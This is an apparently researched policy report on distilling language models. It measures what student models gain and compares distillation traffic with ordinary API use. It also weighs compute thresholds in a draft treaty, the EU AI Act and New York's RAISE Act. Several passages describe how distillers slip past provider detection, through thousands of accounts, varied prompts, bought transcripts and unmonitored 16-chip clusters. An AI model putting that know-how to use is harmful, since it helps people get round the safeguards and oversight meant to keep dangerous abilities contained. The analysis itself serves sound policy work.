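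How well a student does on other tasks also depends on its teacher. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), distilling an 8-billion-parameter science model into a Qwen3 model of the same size raised the student's score on the target task from 19.3 to 31.3. Distilling from a version of the teacher that had overfitted to the task raised that score further but made the student much worse at other tasks.

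However, distillation doesn't always narrow what the student learns. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports pretraining experiments in which learning from a teacher's probabilities improved prediction of unfamiliar kinds of text by up to 8.9%, compared with at most 4.3% for text like the training data.

There is much less evidence on long tasks. SWE-smith's software agent often got stuck repeating the same action, which suggests that short tests could miss a serious weakness. Suppose a student gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and its teacher 99.5%. A test of single steps would show little difference between them, but on a task that requires 100 correct steps, the student would succeed 37% of the time and the teacher 61%.

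### Public and private tests

If open models score well because of contamination, they should do worse on unpublished questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a model's inflation gap as its score on a public test minus its score on equally difficult unpublished tasks. The paper cites a study in which some of 20 models scored up to 16 points higher on a public question-answering test than on a carefully matched copy.

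Recent benchmarks with public and private parts don't show that public scores are more inflated for open models than for closed ones. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. It reports that open models scored 3.8 points higher on average on the public tasks, compared with 4.8 points for Anthropic's models, 5.2 for Google's and 8.4 for OpenAI's. The paper doesn't treat these gaps as evidence of contamination, since the two sets may differ in difficulty. *GIM* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.97 between public and private results across 47 model configurations, with no model clearly inflated on the public part.

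Splitting a test into public and private halves can still miss the effect that Spiesberger and colleagues found, because training on reworded public questions may also raise scores on the private half. A different private test is more revealing, but it also changes the skill being tested.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran such a comparison on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI placed it near the older GPT-5, about eight months behind the leading US models. takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026) reports that in CAISI's tests the model scored 90% on the public science test GPQA, one point behind Opus 4.6, but about 32% on a private cybersecurity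 test, where GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

The contrast could mean that public tests overstate the ability of DeepSeek's model, or only that the model is weaker at cybersecurity. CAISI may also have a political interest in the result, and The Decoder notes that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap between US and Chinese models. DeepSeek says it distilled V4 from its own specialist models, so the comparison doesn't show what a student gains from a rival's model.

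### A protocol for measuring the gain

A fair measurement of what a student learned would combine several safeguards:

1. Test the same base model before and after distillation, with the same prompts and limits on answer length. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares R1's students with chat versions of the corresponding models, so that skill at following instructions doesn't count as reasoning.
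2. Train another copy of the base model on an equal amount of human-written data for the same questions.
3. Use questions published after the developers had finished collecting the training data. The February 2026 contest known as HMMT, for example, provides 33 new problems for models trained before then.
4. Average at least ten runs, use several contests, and give a standard error that allows for the choice of problems as well as the seeds.
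5. Include tasks outside the trained subject, such as factual questions and long agent tasks, and report losses along with gains.
6. Include discarded answers in the generation compute.

Private questions are a useful addition, but they don't replace published results. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) points out that outsiders can't easily audit a closed test, and that developers can still try many versions of a model in private and disclose only the best score.

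Few studies include a control trained on human-written solutions. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that training on 20 long reasoning traces was enough to make Qwen2.5-32B reason at length, but training on human-written solutions was not, even after several rounds of refinement. Similarly, *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that traces from a reasoning model consistently improved the student, while long solutions constructed by other means did not. Both results suggest that the teacher's traces contribute more than extra practice does.

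### Applying the protocol to an R1 student

DeepSeek reported that R1's 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, but gave no score for the base model. Generating the training data once would have taken about 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The table starts with the whole published score as the gain, then applies as much of the protocol as published results allow.

| Measurement | Gain (points) | Generation compute (FLOP) | Points per 10²⁰ FLOP |
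|---|---|---|---|
| Published AIME 2024 score, no base subtracted | 55.5 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 17.3 |
| Ten runs, base model subtracted | 31.6 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 9.9 |
| Same comparison on AIME 2025 | 30.3 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 9.5 |
| AIME 2025, compared with the base model's chat version | 28.3 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 8.8 |
| Same gain, with the most discarded answers | 28.3 | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.5 |

Subtracting the base model's score makes a large difference, but there is very little change from moving to fresh problems. The 28.3-point gain is also too large to be luck, because its standard error is about 8 points even assuming the two models' results on each problem are independent.

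The largest uncertainty is in the compute. If DeepSeek discarded as many answers as its reported chip time allows, the gain per FLOP falls by a factor of about 19, a much bigger change than all the corrections to the score combined.

The chat version is only a rough substitute for the human-written control, because Alibaba trained it on different data and a different amount of it. The calculation also covers only competition mathematics. On factual accuracy, where R1's students did worse than ordinary chat models, the gain per FLOP could be negative.

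## How distillation volumes compare with ordinary customer use

An outside developer who distils a commercial model sends the provider the same kind of requests as any other customer. Whether the volume alone would look unusual depends on how the number of tokens needed for the datasets compares with the number ordinary customers use.

### What ordinary customers use

Most companies reach commercial models through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. At its developer conference in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported API traffic of 6 billion tokens a minute. It later reported more than 15 billion, in an announcement that The Stack dates to 31 March 2026. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

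Individual customers account for large amounts of this use. HackerNoon's *Who's Used One Trillion Plus OpenAI Tokens?* describes a list of 30 companies, including Salesforce, Shopify and Canva, said to have each used more than a trillion OpenAI tokens. The list is unofficial, compiled from a slide at the October conference, and appears to give running totals rather than yearly use. The 2026 figures are more reliable. Pichai said that nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year, and that more than 2,000 had passed 100 billion. The investor Tunguz cites a Microsoft projection that more than 250 customers would each exceed a trillion tokens a year.

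A coding agent's daily token use has to be estimated. If the agent rereads the full record at every turn, a 100-turn task whose record grows to 100,000 tokens takes about 5 million tokens, so someone who runs 20 such tasks a day would use about 100 million. That is heavy use compared with Google's API traffic, which averages about 3.5 million tokens a day for each of the 9 million developers who build with its models. That average is less than one such task, and much of the traffic comes from finished applications.

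| User | Tokens per day | Tokens per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One person running 20 long agent tasks a day (illustrative) | 100 million | 3 billion |
| Customer using 100 billion tokens a year | 270 million | 8.2 billion |
| Customer using 1 trillion tokens a year | 2.7 billion | 82 billion |
| All OpenAI API traffic, March 2026 | 22 trillion | 650 trillion |
| All Google API traffic, July 2026 | 32 trillion | 950 trillion |

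### The datasets in hours of customer traffic

The number of examples in a dataset is a poor measure of how many tokens it contains. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* lists Alpaca at 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens, about twice the earlier estimate of 4.8 million. It lists OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, at 1.2 million prompts and roughly 10 billion tokens. OpenThoughts 3 has 23 times as many prompts as Alpaca but about a thousand times as many tokens, largely because its examples contain long reasoning traces.

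A customer that uses a trillion tokens a year averages 114 million an hour. The table converts the size of each main dataset into hours of use at that rate. All the compute figures are for a teacher with R1's 37 billion active parameters so that the datasets can be compared, which makes the figure for phi-1 lower than the earlier one for GPT-3.5.

| Dataset | Examples | Tokens | Generation compute (FLOP) | Time at 1 trillion tokens a year | Main gain |
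|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 4.8 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3 minutes | Manner of an assistant |
| s1, kept traces | 1,000 | 5 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3 minutes | Competition mathematics, mostly elicited |
| s1, all traces | 59,029 | 295 million | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 hours | As above |
| SWE-Gym, all attempts | 491 kept | 105 million | 7.8 × 10¹⁸ | 55 minutes | Software repair |
| phi-1's generated text | not reported | 1.18 billion | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 10 hours | Short Python programs |
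| Orca, with prompts | 6 million | 3.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 29 hours | Reasoning and examinations |
| R1, kept text | 804,745 | 4.3 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 38 hours | Mathematics, code and science |
| R1, with the most discarded text | 804,745 kept | 82 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 30 days | As above |
| OpenThoughts 3 | 1.2 million | 10 billion | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 3.6 days | General reasoning |
| phi-4's generated text | not reported | 400 billion | 3.0 × 10²² | 146 days | Much of a model's pretraining |

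The token counts for s1, Orca and R1's discarded text depend on the assumptions made earlier, but the ranking is clear because the pretraining corpus is about 80,000 times the size of the thousand-example set.

These times probably make reasoning data look more ordinary than it is, because providers count all tokens processed, which normally includes prompts. In R1's mathematics examples, about 98% of the tokens are in the answer. In the 100-turn agent task, the model writes at most 100,000 of the 5 million tokens it processes, or 2%. A customer that used its trillion tokens on such agent tasks would receive no more than 20 billion written tokens a year. Measured against that 20 billion, R1's kept text equals 11 weeks of use instead of 38 hours.

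### The campaigns that US companies and agencies report

The best-known figures for distillation of commercial models come from the companies that object to it. Anthropic's February 2026 count covered DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds much larger numbers, mostly for the summer of 2026. Anthropic counts exchanges rather than tokens, so the table converts them at both 1,000 tokens per exchange, enough for a question and about a page of answer, and 25,000 tokens per exchange.

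| Company | Period | Exchanges (at least) | Tokens, low | Tokens, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February report | 150,000 | 150 million | 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February report | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | February report | 13 million | 13 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million | 151 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 23 million | 23 billion | 575 billion |
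| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 12 billion | 300 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 85 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 400 million | 10 billion |

The high assumption comes from Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. That is 35 to 93 times R1's kept text. Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax is somewhat lower, at about 7,700 tokens per exchange. Fortune (2026) describes the alleged conversations as long and high in tokens, which supports the upper part of the range.

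For agent work, the two assumptions may refer to different quantities. If Anthropic counts each turn as an exchange, each exchange in the 100-turn task above adds about 1,000 new tokens, but the model processes about 50,000. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would then equal 130,000 such tasks, still about 26 times the 5,016 trajectories used to train SWE-smith's student model.

Many of the exchanges had purposes other than collecting answers for training. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu and says most of them were used to clean text Zhipu had already extracted. It says Alibaba also used Claude to build training environments and study model designs, and several of the companies used it as a grader. Moonshot allegedly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, nearly 300,000 in one ten-day period. It allegedly showed customers Claude's answers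 as if they came from its Kimi models, and saved at least some of those answers.

Totals from different reports also overlap. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by a Washington think tank, gives Anthropic's earlier count for Alibaba as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Most of that period falls within the period covered by the 151 million count, so the two totals can't be added together. SCSP stresses that these are a provider's allegations and have not been independently verified.

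The US government's figure is vaguer. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. A customer that uses a trillion tokens a year averages 2.7 billion a day. If the agencies meant only a few billion, their total would be smaller than the low-end conversion of Anthropic's February count to tokens, so the phrase is probably a loose description rather than a measurement.

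Beijing has rejected the agencies' claims, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In July, Moonshot denied using distillation to create its Kimi K3 model, according to *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* in Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

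### How much the campaigns contributed

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model gained, and the two sides' estimates of that gain differ widely. The US agencies say that distillation is the core of the accused companies' strategy and that it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. Anthropic says it found significant gains in coding, agent work and reasoning in its own research, using fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. It also says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three generations of its Qwen models. None of them has published a measured gain for a rival's model.

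The small experiments make Anthropic's claim about quantity plausible. SWE-smith's student gained 33 points on software repair from about 5,000 trajectories, and the low estimate of MiniMax's text alone is three times the amount kept for R1's distillation. But the students in these experiments started from base models with little or no training in the skill. A company that already runs large-scale reinforcement learning has less to gain from the same examples.

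Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would barely affect its next model. He thought Moonshot's and MiniMax's volumes were large enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens and a set ten times that size would be reasonable. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies' results, because teacher text can be hard to fit into an existing training process and can't replace the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning.

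In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argued that distillation's contribution is shrinking as reinforcement learning grows. He put typical fine-tuning sets at about a million prompts and said that good prompts are often harder to get than answers. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a subject where it is far behind. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which US companies have a large lead. A rival could collect a first set of answers from a frontier model and then begin its own training. He also noted that builders of open reasoning datasets have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, which fits the finding that R1 was not the best teacher for most students.

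Lambert has a stake too, since he has built open models partly with synthetic data from other developers' systems. His premise that a teacher's answers are very hard to train on without its reasoning may not hold for agents. OpenAI's study suggests that the visible record of an agent's work is often a good substitute for that reasoning.

Accounts differ on whether data from Claude Fable 5 contributed to Kimi K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. Anthropic's September report says that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. The attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up and switched to models with weaker safeguards.

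The agencies' dates are also doubtful. Their advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't be right as written.

Trends in general capability don't settle the question either. SCSP reads approximate values off a chart of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The US lead over China fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. The narrowing came more than a year before the campaigns that Anthropic dates to the spring and summer of 2026, so those campaigns can't have caused it, though earlier distillation might have. SCSP says the benchmarks can't separate the effects of Chinese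 engineering from those of distillation. The Reuters review in The Straits Times covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. This shows that the practice is common, but not how much capability it adds.

### Which volumes stand out

Datasets that teach a narrow skill or a way of reasoning don't stand out by volume. A customer using a trillion tokens a year uses as many tokens as SWE-Gym contains in an hour, and as many as R1's kept text contains in less than two days. Google alone has nearly 500 customers of that size. One of the more than 2,000 customers using above 100 billion tokens a year could collect R1's kept text in 16 days. However, a long-reasoning dataset would noticeably increase written output if the customer otherwise ran agents that mostly read.

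A pretraining corpus stands out if one customer generates it quickly. Producing phi-4's 400 billion tokens in two weeks would take 29 billion a day, more than ten times the daily traffic of a trillion-token customer. It would not be noticeable in a large provider's total, since Google's API handles 400 billion tokens in 18 minutes. Rephrased web pages, like those in FinePhrase, can be generated without a commercial provider.

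Alibaba's alleged campaign, the largest reported, averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day. That is 0.6 to 15 times the traffic of a trillion-token customer, depending on how many tokens each exchange is assumed to use. A single account with traffic at the top of that range would be hard to miss. But Anthropic says the traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, which averages fewer than 860 per account. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange, each account would average about 21 million tokens that day, roughly as many as four of the long coding tasks described above.

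Smaller efforts are even harder to detect by volume. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests in July from more than 4,000 users who were trying to extract hidden reasoning. If each request used 25,000 tokens, the total would be 400 million, as much as a customer with annual use of a trillion tokens gets through in three and a half hours. OpenAI identified the requests by their extraction pattern. Anthropic likewise cites near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times, synchronised timing and shared payment methods, but a careful distiller could vary all of these.

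Some distillation adds no traffic. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had logged them through third-party applications and routing services.

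## What small generation workloads mean for monitoring thresholds

Request volumes rarely reveal distillation, so a rule limiting it would probably have to apply to the student's training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, is a good test case because its limits are exact. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. People could keep using existing models under the treaty.

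### Testing the draft agreement's thresholds

| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report with all code and training data, and approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, for any training | Banned |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count as training runs under the draft, but generating a dataset with an existing teacher model doesn't, so none of these limits apply to it.

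The student's training counts toward the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, but it can use very little compute. Fine-tuning s1 on a thousand reasoning traces took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold. Training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took at most 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, assuming low-precision arithmetic at half the chips' maximum speed. At that rate, training DeepSeek's student would take less than two days.

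Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, and it's exactly what s1's developers used.

A cluster of that size could run the teacher too. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and R1's 671 billion parameters fill about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek spent on its fine-tuning data would take 13 days on 16 chips. A group with $500,000 worth of chips could therefore generate the data and train the student in about 15 days without using a declared facility. This assumes the group generates text as efficiently as DeepSeek did, which may be difficult on so few chips.

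Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP as the monitoring threshold partly because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. That is reasonable for a model trained from scratch, but a distilled student starts from a base model that may already have had more than 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. The draft's bans account for this by setting the limit for further training at a tenth of the general limit, but the draft has only one monitoring threshold. Reducing that threshold tenfold for further training of existing models would bring DeepSeek's student under monitoring, but not s1.

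The thresholds also apply to each run separately, and the draft's article on training has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Five rounds of fine-tuning at 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP each would total 1.25 × 10²² FLOP without any round reaching the threshold. Inspectors might treat the rounds as one process, since the definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play", but the developer could argue they were separate projects.

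### What the rules on chips and research would still catch

Clusters larger than 16 H100s would have to be in declared facilities. Inspectors there could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the operator's description of it. These checks are meant to rule out prohibited training. An operator generating a dataset could truthfully declare that it was running an existing model, and a rerun would confirm it. The draft also lets inspectors slow the connections between chips, because large-scale training needs much faster connections than inference does. Data generation is inference, so slower connections would not prevent it.

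The checks are more useful once a training run exceeds 10²² FLOP. The developer would then have to show inspectors all its training data, which could reveal a large collection of another model's reasoning traces. The developer would also be limited to techniques on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body could leave distillation off that list. Neither rule would apply to DeepSeek's student.

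The draft's restrictions on research have no compute threshold. They cover improvements to training methods for general-purpose models that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed. Inventing a much more efficient way to distil a general model could be covered. Following a published recipe probably wouldn't be, because the developer isn't improving the method, and the draft explicitly permits research on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities.

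Reinforcement learning is a harder case because generating answers is part of training, and the draft doesn't specify whether the FLOP spent on those answers counts. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experiment in reinforcement learning without a teacher, generation took an estimated 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training once on every answer would have taken about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is just below the monitoring threshold. Adding generation brings the total to 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just above it. The much larger Beam run would have needed about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for training alone, so the draft would ban it whether or not generation counts.

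The agreement's director-general can lower the thresholds immediately if many models turn out to be strong for their training compute and delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China, approves it. But the director-general could use this power only after learning about models that nobody had to report.

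### How existing laws count generated data

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in counting generation compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties for its developer. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, includes synthetic data generation in that total.

The European Commission's July guidelines (2025) explain how to count generation compute. A developer that trains on non-public synthetic data should count the compute used to generate all of it, including discarded samples. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100. Developers need not count the compute used to train a teacher model or to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other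 public text.

These rules would hardly affect the R1-style student. The European Commission includes the training compute of any weights that a developer builds on, so the student's total starts with the estimated 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about that, from its base model. Even if DeepSeek generated and discarded as much text as its chip time allows, generation would add only 0.2%, and the total would remain below a third of the EU threshold.

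The company that distils might not have a model provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For this base model, that threshold is about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 300 times the compute used in DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

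The exemption for public data also creates a gap, because one organisation can generate and publish a dataset and another can train on it without counting the generation compute. For private data, the European Commission expects compute estimates to be accurate to within 30%, but a customer who buys answers from a model of undisclosed size has no good way to make that estimate.

Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) says that the original version of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. That version defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

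New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and a separate test based on the cost of compute. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention generated data.

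An early New York State Senate text of the bill would have required developers to describe how they test whether their model could help create another dangerous foundation model. The amended law does not list this testing among the subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover.

Even the original clause would not have covered a project like DeepSeek's. Creating the data cost about $10,000, and training the 32-billion-parameter student would add about $1,400 at the same chip price. The total is less than a four-hundredth of the $5 million minimum. R1 also took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the clause wouldn't have applied to its students regardless of their cost.

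Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as bringing New York closer to California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Cooley, the new definition of a frontier model follows California's, so neither state now singles out distilled models. Both laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A university or small company that distils a model would usually not face those duties even if the definition included distilled models.

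### Five possible remedies

The table applies five changes to the draft agreement. The output cap is an illustrative figure, since the draft has none.

| Change | s1's student | DeepSeek's 32B student | What an inspector has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10¹⁹ FLOP, unmonitored | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, unmonitored | Size of the training run |
| Add generation compute | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, unmonitored | 2.8 to 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, unmonitored | Teacher's size and all the text it wrote |
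| Add the teacher's training compute | Banned if the teacher's exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP | More than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, banned | Where the data came from and what the teacher took to train |
| Lower thresholds tenfold for reused models | Unmonitored | Monitored | Whether the developer used a teacher |
| Cap output at 1 billion tokens a month per customer | Within the cap | Kept text takes more than four months | Who controls each account |
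| Test the student | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | That the model exists, and how it performs |

#### Adding generation compute

Counting generation compute fixes an obvious omission, but it still leaves both students below the monitoring threshold. It matters most for data that takes many failed attempts to produce. In the earlier example of a teacher that solves one problem in a thousand, generating 100,000 correct answers takes about 7.4 × 10²² FLOP, while training a 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes only 2 × 10²⁰. Including generation puts this project well above the threshold, which it would not reach on training compute alone. Counting generation is therefore more useful for detecting attempts to surpass a teacher than attempts to copy one.

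This change would push few ordinary fine-tuning projects over the threshold, but developers would need much more detailed records. A company may use one generated dataset for several models, or use only part of it, so the rule would have to specify how to divide the compute. The European Commission counts discarded samples but not failed experiments in data generation, so a developer could avoid counting a batch of rejected answers by describing it as a failed experiment. An inspector would also have to connect a file of text to the chips that produced it, which may be in another country.

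#### Attributing the teacher's compute to the student

Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would catch nearly every student of a strong model. But the amount added depends only on the teacher, so Alpaca's 52,000 short answers would be treated the same as DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens, and a single answer from the teacher in the training data could turn a permitted run into a banned one.

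The rule would therefore cover a large amount of lawful work. Companies routinely distil their own models, and public web pages, including those DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, already contain a lot of chatbot text. Under a strict rule, almost any new model trained on recent web text would inherit the compute of several teachers. Applying the rule only above a minimum amount of teacher text would help, but s1 shows that a thousand examples can have a large effect.

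A fairer version would attribute only the share of the teacher's ability that reached the student (Barnett's α), but nobody has measured that share reliably. Inspectors would also need training figures that commercial developers keep secret.

#### Lowering thresholds for reused models

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, proposes a simpler adjustment, a tenfold allowance for reused models. They wrote it for the EU and US laws, but in the draft agreement it would lower the monitoring threshold to 10²¹ FLOP, so DeepSeek's student model would need approval.

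The new threshold would also cover many ordinary projects that use teacher text, such as fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 24 billion tokens. Sixteen H100s could reach the threshold in under 18 hours. Covering s1 would require a thousandfold reduction, to 10¹⁹ FLOP. A single H100 could reach that in less than three hours, so inspectors could hardly review every job of that size.

The adjustment works differently under the EU's law, because the EU counts the base model's pretraining. Lowering the EU threshold tenfold gives 10²⁴ FLOP, which both students exceed before distillation begins. Whether a student crosses the threshold then depends almost entirely on the size of its base model and very little on how much the teacher contributed.

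Pistillo and Villalobos also recommend that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because general performance rises by about 2%, a statistically significant amount, at 14.4%. DeepSeek's fine-tuning took only about 0.09% of its base model's estimated pretraining compute, yet the student scored about 46 points higher in competition mathematics than a chat model built on the same base. A rule based on average performance will miss changes like this.

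Pistillo and Villalobos also recommend that regulators consider how much compute a model uses when it runs, which may matter more for reasoning models. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can replace roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. A student that has learned to write long traces benefits from this kind of exchange, but a limit on training compute doesn't count the extra compute used when the model runs.

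#### Capping output tokens

A provider can easily measure usage against a cap on output tokens. Under a monthly cap of 1 billion tokens per account, s1's developers could collect all 59,000 of their traces with one account. Generating the text that DeepSeek kept would take one account more than four months, or five accounts one month. Anthropic alleges that some distillation campaigns used thousands of accounts.

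The cap would also interrupt large businesses with no interest in distillation. A customer that processes a trillion tokens a year through coding agents might receive about 1.7 billion output tokens a month. Exempting such customers would give distillers a reason to obtain outputs through them.

On-policy distillation and grading stay under an output cap because the teacher writes little or nothing. The provider could instead cap every token the teacher processes, but agents reread so much text that they would reach that cap sooner than most distillers. A provider's cap can't apply to a teacher whose weights are public, since anyone with enough memory can run it privately.

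#### Testing the student

A capability test can catch a model whether it learned from a thousand examples, purchased transcripts or a teacher's scores. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the resulting model's capabilities, but nobody can predict those confidently before training. They therefore use compute as a substitute, and would also evaluate models trained between the monitoring threshold and the general ban. Both students fall below that range. Extending the evaluations to a sample of smaller projects would address the gap more directly than changing the compute formula again.

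The European Commission can already classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An early version of California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also tried to combine compute and capability criteria. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, it would have covered models trained with enough compute to be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

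Inspectors can test a student model only after it exists, and only if they know about it, so a developer that keeps a small model private might never attract their attention. A general index can also miss a large gain in software work or cybersecurity. Testing all strong models would burden harmless models that specialize in mathematics or translation, so the law would need to target particular dangerous abilities. Inspectors would also have to let the model use its tools and reason at length, because a short test could seriously underestimate it.

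### Why a cap on frontier training might still work

A defender of the draft could accept all these gaps and still think it would achieve its main purpose, because distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist. If nobody may train a more capable teacher, students can catch up to today's best models but have nothing better to copy. Anyone allowed to use the teacher already has access to its abilities, so a weaker copy doesn't raise the highest level of AI capability.

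The draft would also ban a new pretraining run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, so distillers would have to start from existing base models or train smaller ones. A modest fine-tuning set can't fill the gaps in these models' knowledge. Large reinforcement learning runs like Beam's, which could produce new abilities, would exceed the limit on further training. On this view, DeepSeek's student is the kind of low-risk project that the agreement should leave alone, and monitoring it would divert inspectors from more important work.

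This is a strong argument about the frontier, but spreading an ability can be dangerous in itself. A provider can refuse a harmful request or close an account. Once the ability is in a private student model on 16 unmonitored chips, nobody outside the group running it can do either. The argument is therefore much less persuasive for rules meant to keep hacking skills away from criminals.

Compute savings also weaken the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, which is why they want to restrict research as well as training. If distillation cut training compute tenfold, it would equal about two years of that progress. A new model trained just below 10²⁴ FLOP with a strong teacher might then match one trained with nearly 10²⁵ FLOP. If better models already existed, the new model would only be catching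 up, but the savings would still use up much of the safety margin that the drafters wanted.

R1-Zero is more troubling for the defender. Its score in competition mathematics rose by 62 points without a stronger teacher, and the whole run used only about an eighth of the compute the draft allows for further training an existing model. Inspectors would probably have to approve such a run, but the ban wouldn't stop it. Today's leading models have already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the same compute may improve them much less, but nobody has published a measurement that would settle this.

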